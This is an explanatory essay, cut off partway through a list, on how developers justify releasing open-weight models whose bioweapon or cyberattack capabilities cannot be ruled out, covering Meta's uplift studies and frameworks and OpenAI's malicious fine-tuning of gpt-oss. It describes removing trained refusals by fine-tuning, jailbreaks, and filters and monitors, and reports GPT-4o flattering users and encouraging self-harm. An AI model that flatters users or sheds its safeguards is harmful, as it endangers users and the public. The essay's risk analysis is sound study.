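# How developers justify releasing open-weight AI models whose dangerous capabilities cannot be ruled out

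## What a safety argument loses when model weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are hosted, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and users receive only the model's answers. Developers of both kinds may test a new model for dangerous capabilities, chiefly whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Sometimes the tests cannot rule out such a capability. The developer of a hosted model can then release it behind safeguards that the developer operates, but the developer of an open-weight model has to justify the release in some other way.

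### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model turns the user's text into numbers, puts those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights, so anyone who has the weights file has the product of that training. For leading models, training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

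A company can keep a model entirely to itself, offer it through an app, let other programs send it requests, or let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) on the company's servers. In all these cases the company keeps the weights. Publishing them gives outsiders more access, but the release is usually not open source in the usual sense, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Many also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms restrain anyone who intends to ignore them, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

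Someone who has downloaded a model can run it unmonitored, fine-tune it, rewrite the software around it and share the altered copy. This lets hospitals keep patient data on their own machines and researchers adapt a model to a language its developer ignored. Misuse depends on the same freedoms. A model's size limits them somewhat. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and therefore expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But only one such actor has to modify a model before others can copy and share the altered version.

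Developers also cannot recall a model once they have published its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw that model. A site like Hugging Face can delete its copy, which deters casual users but does not remove copies on private disks.

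### Which safeguards survive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company decides whether to release a model, lists three claims that a safety argument for a capable hosted model can rest on when the threat is malicious users: users cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitors catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or the people with access will not misuse it. Each claim depends on particular safeguards, and publishing the weights affects them differently.

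| Safeguard | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | They travel with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them |
| Guardrails such as input and output filters | The provider's servers block dangerous requests and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring | The developer searches traffic for signs of misuse | The developer sees no traffic |
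| Bans and identity checks | The developer closes accounts and vets customers | There are no accounts to close |
| Patches | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops serving the model | Existing copies keep running |

Of these, only the refusals come with the download, and they are fragile. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at best make removing them burdensome. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals, even when no one intends it to. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes risk mitigation for open-weight models as still immature.

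Safeguards on hosted models are also imperfect, but the developer can keep adjusting them. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a deliberately blunt guardrail that blocked almost all biology queries, then refined the guardrail. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot later loosen or tighten its safeguards in this way.

### The inability argument

For some years, developers of hosted models hardly needed their safeguards to justify release, because they could argue that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, illustrates this inability argument with a robber who will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. It illustrates a control argument with an able-bodied robber in jail. The inability argument holds even if the developer publishes the model and removes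 every restriction, but the control argument depends on keeping the weights secure, because the developer cannot enforce restrictions on a stolen or published copy.

A proper inability argument starts with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. They work out how someone could use an unrestricted model to do catastrophic harm, then design proxy tasks, which are safe exercises chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The developer fine-tunes the model to do these tasks and shows that it still fails. This failure supports the argument only if fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do, the red team is about as inventive as real attackers, and the model stays incapable for as long as people use it.

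The last condition is the difficult one to meet with open weights, because people keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model, such as new prompting methods or software that lets it work in steps. A developer can watch for such advances and withdraw a hosted model if they make it dangerous, but it cannot withdraw published weights, so it needs a wide margin of safety on the day of release. Tse and colleagues likewise conclude, in a framework that the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write, that tests on an open-weight model should trigger concern at a lower level of capability than tests on a hosted one.

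*Safety Cases* calls the inability argument strong when it applies but says it scales poorly, because a model able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says developers rely primarily on inability, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability will not remain the main argument once systems cross dangerous thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems for which this would no longer be true.

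### Two releases in 2025

Anthropic gave up the argument for one of its models a month later. The company sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, is required when a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explains that ASL-3 is also required when it has not yet determined that a model is far enough below that threshold. To use a lower level, the company must therefore show that the model is unable to give such help.

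Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter Level 3 standard, though it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It added that determining whether a model has crossed the threshold takes longer the closer the model is to it.

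Nearly all the protections Anthropic then turned on for Opus 4 depended on Anthropic hosting the model. Separate AI models checked inputs and outputs in real time and blocked a narrow class of biological-weapons content. Slower monitors reviewed conversations afterwards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections) and aimed to strengthen its filters against new ones within days to weeks. The other half of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the standard Anthropic applied, is a set of more than 100 security controls. They are mainly meant to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model without any of these protections. Publishing the weights would have let anyone do the same.

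OpenAI's turn came in July, with ChatGPT Agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. Its threshold for "High" biological capability is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) the company said that it had no definitive evidence of such help but would treat the model as High anyway. The test results show why it found the question hard to close:

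- On correcting faulty laboratory protocols, the agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but stayed below the median score of scientists with doctorates, which was 42%.
- On obscure practical knowledge about making biological threats, every model tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, at 63%, and none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.
- On ten very hard questions that called for thorough literature searches, picked because OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually failed them, the agent got four right. The earlier model had averaged 1.5.
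- Seven biosecurity experts who tried a version without refusals saw substantial help for people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

OpenAI said it was cautious because recent gains that each looked minor could together push a model past the threshold for dangerous capability. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations".

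The system card also gives a rough idea of how much those mitigations contributed. Red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote prompts meant to draw out forbidden biological help. Refusal training alone produced a safe answer to about 88% of them. For the other 12% or so, OpenAI relied on filters that checked all of the agent's traffic. If OpenAI had published the weights, roughly one in eight of those prompts would have worked before anyone had altered the model. OpenAI also reasoned that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which gives monitors time to notice and ban the account, but nobody monitors a downloaded copy.

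None of this shows that a novice could have made a weapon with either model. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on real-world uplift mixed, and some experts stress that equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill remain serious obstacles. Still, OpenAI later gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same precautionary treatment as ChatGPT Agent. By 2026 Anthropic had moved from doubt to concluding, with some uncertainty, that its Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and it gave only vetted users direct access. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If so, the doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI had about their own models in mid-2025 would have applied to the best open-weight models by about mid-2026.

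### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the arguments that remain

A developer that can no longer show inability may still defend publication, and much then turns on which risk it is talking about. Absolute risk is the total expected harm once the model is available, whatever else is available. Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Marginal risk is the part that the release adds:

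marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

Here E stands for expected value. The second term is not zero, because a world without the release still has a baseline of other models, search engines and textbooks. For example, if expected harm were 100 units without the release and 101 with it, the absolute risk would be 101 and the marginal risk would be 1. Marginal risk could be negative if defenders gained more from the model than attackers did. Even if each release adds little risk, the total can grow over many releases.

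The answer can depend on the baseline. OpenAI measures its High biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2025 does not change it. A separate clause in the same policy, on marginal risk, allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High-capability system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

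Four arguments for publishing weights remain open to a developer whose ordinary tests cannot exclude danger.

A model may stay below the danger threshold even after tampering. To show this, the developer tampers with the model as an attacker might, removing its refusals and training it to do better at the dangerous task, and then reports that it still falls below the threshold. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss.

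A developer can argue that publication adds little risk because, whatever the model's dangerous uses are, people can already do much the same with existing models and other tools. To support this argument, the developer has to name a baseline and compare the new model with it.

The developer may have removed the dangerous capability before release, by filtering hazardous material out of the training data or by using later training to make the model lose what it has learned. The aim is to leave little dangerous capability in the model even if someone removes its refusals.

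Finally, the benefits of release may outweigh the risk. Tse and colleagues sort these benefits into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

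## Llama, uplift studies and the first marginal-risk arguments

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models. The company let approved researchers download the weights, saying this would help them work on problems such as bias, toxicity and misinformation. Within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

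On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta appeared to have released LLaMA without "any meaningful risk assessment", although it should have known that the weights would spread. They asked what assessments Meta had made, whether it had considered giving researchers access through its own servers instead, and whether it had a policy on when a model should not be public. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

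The senators noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This was a fair point about refusals, but it was weak evidence of added harm from the release, because a fraudster can write such a note without any model. Their point about control was stronger, since the provider of a hosted model can respond to abuse as it appears.

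Meta published the weights of the next model, Llama 2, openly in July 2023, and trained its chat version to refuse harmful requests. People with the weights could cheaply remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Better refusals therefore could not settle the argument over open release, and the debate turned to how much harm a freely available model adds.

### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for answering that question. Foundation models are general-purpose models such as language models and image generators. The 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profit groups, and one worked at Meta. They wanted anyone who warned of a particular misuse to work through six steps:

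1. Identify the threat: who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk, taking those existing risks and defences into account.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with new defences built on open models.
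6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two cases and got opposite answers. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk. Photoshop and face-swapping tools had existed for years, and one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But open image models let people without any skill make pictures of a specific person, many of the models run on a phone, and users can easily get around their guardrails. They cited real incidents and saw no good way to stop the models from spreading.

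They judged that the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities was low. Attackers already had tools for this, while defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They added that their judgement assumed better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. It applied to the models of early 2024, and a developer cannot extend it to a later release without checking that assumption again.

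Kapoor and colleagues then reviewed seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. This helps explain why researchers had been arguing about different things. Some could correctly report that an open model gives accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and others could correctly answer that the same information is on the internet, but neither group had measured what difference the model made.

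Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. By itself, though, it does not show that open models increase risk or that the added risk is small. People who think a developer must prove a release safe will see the missing evidence as a reason to hold back, while those who think critics must prove harm will see it as a reason to go ahead. The six steps do not settle who has the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues also said that their framework could not decide a release by itself, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of. They left out scenarios in which AI takes over.

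In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and hosted models.

### The US government decides to wait and measure

An executive order of October 2023 required the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. It concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights for dual-use models, meaning powerful models that could also serve dangerous purposes.

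The agency reached this conclusion through what it called marginal risk analysis. The law firm Akin Gump explained in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that this meant considering the risks specific to open weights and not the risks of AI in general. That makes sense for an agency deciding whether to regulate open weights, but it excludes any danger that hosted models pose equally, however large.

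NTIA left open the possibility of later restrictions. It wanted the government to collect evidence, through mandatory audits and disclosures if appropriate, and to develop benchmarks that could trigger action. FedScoop reported that this action could include limits on access to models. The recommendation therefore depended on someone measuring how much risk open models add.

### Meta's two uplift studies

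Meta had published such measurements the same month, along with the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two uplift studies, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 volunteers from inside Meta: 31 experts and 31 novices in offensive security | Teams of two, with either no formal training or some training and practical experience (number of teams not given) |
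| Control condition | The same people, earlier, with the internet only | Other teams, with the internet only |
| With the model | Internet and Llama 3 405B | Internet and Llama 3, with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code |
| Task | A simulated hacking challenge, then a different one of similar difficulty | A written plan for a fictitious attack |
| Time | Not given | Six hours |
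| Result | Insignificant uplift for experts and novices | No significant uplift, overall or by subgroup |

In the weapons study, the plans had to cover everything from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Specialists scored each stage on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of success. Meta then used a Delphi process, a structured way of reconciling expert judgements, before combining the scores. It concluded that there was a low risk that releasing Llama 3 would "increase ecosystem risk" from these weapons.

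That is a marginal-risk claim, and Meta chose a fairly demanding baseline for it, because the control groups had the internet but no language model. If they had also had ChatGPT, Llama 3 would probably have made even less difference. The studies were meant to show that Llama 3 added little to a search engine, which is harder to show than that it added little to what rival models already offered.

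A weakness of the cyber study is that all the volunteers worked without the model first and with it second. Practice in the first round may have improved the second-round results, tiredness may have made them worse, and the second challenge may have been slightly harder or easier than the first. Meta could have evened out these effects by having half the volunteers start with the model.

Meta also tested what the model could do alone. The 70-billion-parameter model attacked a vulnerable machine in 20 runs and the 405-billion-parameter model in 23. Both found open ports and network services, but neither broke in. On capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, Llama 3 did no better than ordinary hacking tools. These results support an inability argument, at least for the model as tested. Meta did not describe any attempt to fine-tune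 the model to be more dangerous. OpenAI later criticised earlier open-weight releases for this omission.

### What a small null result can exclude

Meta found no significant uplift, meaning that any difference between the groups was small enough to be plausibly due to chance. The true effect could still be above zero, and how far above zero it could be depends mostly on the size of the study.

Suppose 30 teams write plans with a model's help and 30 without it. Experts score each plan from 0 to 100, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. (These numbers are invented; Meta did not publish the corresponding ones.) The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

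20 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 5.2 points

By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 10 points. If the model really adds 10 points, the study's statistical power, meaning its chance of finding a significant result, is only about 50%. If the model adds 5 points, the power is about 16%. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which would take about 63 teams in each group to detect a 10-point effect and about 250 to detect a 5-point one.

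Now suppose the teams with the model score 3 points higher on average. The result is not significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +13 points. This is good evidence against an uplift of 20 points, but it is compatible with an uplift of 10 points or none.

Uplift is harder to detect when success is rare. If 10% of unaided teams would produce a workable plan and the model doubled this to 20%, a study with 30 teams in each group would detect the doubling about one time in five. It would need around 200 teams in each group to detect it 80% of the time. Yet a developer would want to know before publishing weights if a model could double the number of people able to plan such an attack.

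Meta ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, and said that its sample was large enough. But it did not report the number of teams, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, or a confidence interval, so readers cannot work out how large an uplift the study ruled out. Meta also reported no significant uplift for any individual model size or type of weapon. Those results are less reassuring than the overall one, because splitting a sample lowers the power. In the invented example, with 15 teams in each group, the difference would have to exceed 14 points to be significant.

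Other early studies had the same difficulty. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed several of them, including one with 45 participants that found no statistically significant uplift. Every study that compared a language model against internet access found an increase in risk that was not statistically significant. Chance could easily explain one such result, but several in the same direction could reflect a small real effect, which pooled data or a larger study could test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier work for samples of as few as 8 to 10 people and for short time horizons. Six hours is also short compared with the months an attacker could spend questioning a downloaded model.

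A study like Meta's could also overstate the danger, because a written plan is a poor proxy for an attack. Even a large gain in plan scores might lead to few additional attacks, since the attackers would still have to get the materials and do the laboratory work.

### What a model "uniquely" enables

On 3 February 2025 Meta published rules for future releases in its Frontier AI Framework. In the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta argued that open release helps reduce risk because the company can learn from outsiders' independent assessments.

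The framework starts from catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta worked out threat scenarios, or ways it might come about, and then asked how far a model would help someone carry one out. A model was High risk if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario but did not enable anyone to carry it out. Meta would not release such a model. A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta said it would stop development if it could not mitigate that risk.

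The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear if another model could enable the same harm. Read literally, the word makes the Critical level an odd marginal-risk test. If two companies published equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would uniquely enable an attack, because the attack would still be possible with the other, though together they would account for all of the new danger. An ordinary marginal-risk test also works poorly in this case, which is one reason to doubt that it can serve as a standing rule. But it would at least count a second model that made the attack cheaper or more likely to succeed, whereas a test based on "uniquely" counts only a model without which the attack could not happen.

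In practice, the High level mattered more for open weights because a model could reach it without uniquely enabling anything, and reaching it was enough to block a release. How strict the threshold was depended on the baseline for "significant uplift", especially on whether the comparison group could use other AI models.

Meta released Llama 4 two months later, in April 2025. In the model card, the document that accompanied the weights, Meta said it had tested whether the models could automate cyberattacks or find and exploit vulnerabilities, and had concluded that they did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta described expert-designed evaluations and red-teaming but reported no results, so readers had less to check than they had with Llama 3.

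### From Llama to Muse

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed both the tests and what follows from them.

| Risk level | Response in 2025 | Main test in 2026 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Release | The model could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy |
| High | Do not release | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to one | Deploy with mitigations |
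| Critical | Stop | Continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to one, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |

A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, and "uniquely enables" the outcome if it is an essential controlling factor. The new main test is therefore easier to trigger, and a model can meet it even if a rival's model would contribute just as much. But no level now automatically rules out release. Meta may release a model at any level if it has shown that its mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

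The new framework uses two different baselines. Meta lists an outcome only if people cannot already bring it about with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a rival's release of a general-purpose model does not change this baseline. But in an uplift study, as the framework defines it, the control group can use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". Every capable model that anyone publishes therefore helps the control group too, which makes the next model's uplift look smaller.

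Meta added a requirement for open weights that was missing from the Llama 3 studies as published. Before releasing weights, it trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most the model could do. It also judges mitigations against attackers who can train the model further. If Meta applies this strictly, it will find it very hard to publish the weights of a High-risk model, because so few safeguards still work once the weights are public.

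The day after the new framework came out, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI group, and kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for deployment within its assistant, Meta AI, but did not extend that judgement to releasing the weights.

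Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a small model that has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Zuckerberg explained the policy in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that the only safe path is to concentrate power. Competition was another reason. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that he wanted lower US barriers to open models so that American companies could compete better with Chinese ones.

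The balance-of-power argument is about the benefits of release. It would justify publishing a model that added some risk, provided that the danger from concentrated power was greater. That comparison is hard to make for a particular model without an estimate of the risk it adds. A balance of power among large groups also does not obviously protect anyone from a small group with a biological weapon.

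When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it called the most capable American open-weight model to date. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) justifies the release on the grounds that open weights spread the benefits of AI and help safety research across the field. Meta also advertised that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers, so its size is less of an obstacle to misuse than the parameter count suggests, at least for someone who only wants to run it.

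Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the release thresholds in its framework, which Meta had renamed again, and that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be open. This time it did not argue that the model added little to what was already available. In the announcement, Meta did not say how dangerous the model became when Meta trained it as an attacker would, or whether the extra safety training still worked after such an attack. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report later.

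## gpt-oss, OpenAI's simulated attacker and the decision to release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Less than three weeks earlier, it had launched ChatGPT Agent with filters and monitoring that it could not use for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that determined attackers could also fine-tune the models to cause harm.

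Before release, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, making it as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. It tested the result and argued that even this version fell short of the company's danger threshold. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, called the procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT). All five authors worked at OpenAI. They objected that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. That figure describes the model as released, but an attacker would use an altered version.

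They experimented on the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### What High means, and what OpenAI asked

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High in one of them if it could significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, the same threshold OpenAI had applied to ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, not with rivals' latest models, so High works much like a limit on absolute risk.

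Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and run far more operations. A model rated High for self-improvement would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer working as their assistant.

OpenAI ran its usual tests on gpt-oss-120b as it intended to release it, and found it below High in all three categories. It then asked two more questions:

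- Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would releasing it significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

OpenAI answered no to both. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the fine-tuning experiments and concluded that the model had not reached High. OpenAI did not try to make the model better at self-improvement, because the model was far from High in that area and some extra training seemed unlikely to close the gap.

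### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for training models, can collect specialised data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could do that would have much less need to download it.

The imagined attacker's seven-figure budget might pay for one training run like that of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train the model, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker mostly lacks the data, the expertise and the money for all the failed attempts that come before a successful run.

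MFT took two forms. In anti-refusal training, OpenAI trained the model to comply with requests it had learned to refuse. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on a general science test. Domain-specific training was meant to make the model better at the dangerous subject. For biology, OpenAI gave it more practice with a web browser and biology problems, especially finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task on which early experiments had shown it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, OpenAI had it practise hacking exercises.

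OpenAI used, for both, the reinforcement learning system with which it trains its reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good answers. Few attackers would have a system as good. Wallace and colleagues also thought a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of the biology data. They published only a general description of the method and did not release the tuned models.

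### Four biology tests and their expert baselines

The tests are proxies for steps where an unskilled attacker might get stuck. OpenAI had already run two of them, ProtocolQA and Tacit Knowledge, on ChatGPT Agent.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Explain in a short answer how to fix a published laboratory procedure after someone has put a serious error into it | 54% |
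| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release | About 20% |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on things people usually learn from colleagues or by trying them | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in a procedure that a scientist has used in the laboratory and that is not available online | 36.4% |

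The baselines measure different things, so a model's distance from one can't be compared with its distance from another. The 80% baseline on Tacit Knowledge is the score from choosing the experts' most common answer. This is a hard target because pooling answers cancels out many individual mistakes. The 54% baseline on ProtocolQA comes from 19 scientists with doctorates. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the consensus score.

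OpenAI wrote Gryphon Free Response with help from the company Gryphon Scientific. An AI model grades the answers against detailed lists of what they should contain. Experts scored about 20%, and language models without refusals scored around 70%. Much of that gap may come from the format, since language models readily produce long answers that cover many points. Outscoring experts on this test is weaker evidence of danger than outscoring them at troubleshooting would be.

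OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this study because a model's training data may already include published procedures and even discussions of their errors. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures from their own laboratory work. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. For each procedure they wrote three questions that described a mistake and its result. OpenAI then gave one question per procedure to 12 other experts and to the models. The baseline of 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among those 12 people, so it depends on how well the best two or three of them happened to do.

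### How the tuned model compared

OpenAI compared the tuned model with o3, its own hosted reasoning model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 without refusals. These are the scores in per cent:

| Test | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss-120b | o3 | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking |
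|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 20 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

The tuned model far exceeded the experts on Gryphon Free Response and fell short of the baseline on the other three tests. It scored below o3 on all four, although the text of Wallace and colleagues' paper puts it one point ahead on Tacit Knowledge, contradicting their chart and the model card. The gap with o3 was about a point or less on Gryphon Free Response and Tacit Knowledge, but it was 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench, which both test finding and fixing laboratory errors. OpenAI's claim that the tuned model stayed below o3 in biology therefore depends mainly on troubleshooting.

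The tuned model's scores were closer to those of open models, and it often led. Qwen3 Thinking scored highest on Gryphon Free Response, although Wallace and colleagues considered the differences within noise. Kimi K2 came within about a point of the tuned model on Tacit Knowledge. The tuned model led the best rival by about 4 points on ProtocolQA and by about 7 on TroubleshootingBench. The TroubleshootingBench lead, roughly four questions out of 52, was statistically significant. Even before MFT, gpt-oss was significantly better than the rivals on that test.

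OpenAI concluded in the model card that, on most evaluations, at least one existing open model scored close to the tuned model. This is clearly true of Gryphon Free Response and Tacit Knowledge. It is a matter of judgement for ProtocolQA and hard to defend for TroubleshootingBench, where the tuned model scored 40% higher than the best existing open model.

The conclusion also combines the best results of different rival models. No open model in the comparison was close to the tuned model on every test. Kimi K2 nearly matched it on Tacit Knowledge but scored only about half as high on ProtocolQA. Combining results is partly fair, since an attacker can download several models and ask each the same question. But a novice who gets conflicting answers may not know which to trust.

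OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when their developers released them partway through the work. The company said these newer models showed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. In the table above, including them cuts the tuned model's lead over the best open rival on Tacit Knowledge from 7 points to about 1. Its lead in troubleshooting does not change, because both newer models scored below R1-0528 on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. The evidence that other open models had caught up was therefore mostly about knowledge.

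### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. They ran four more tests:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
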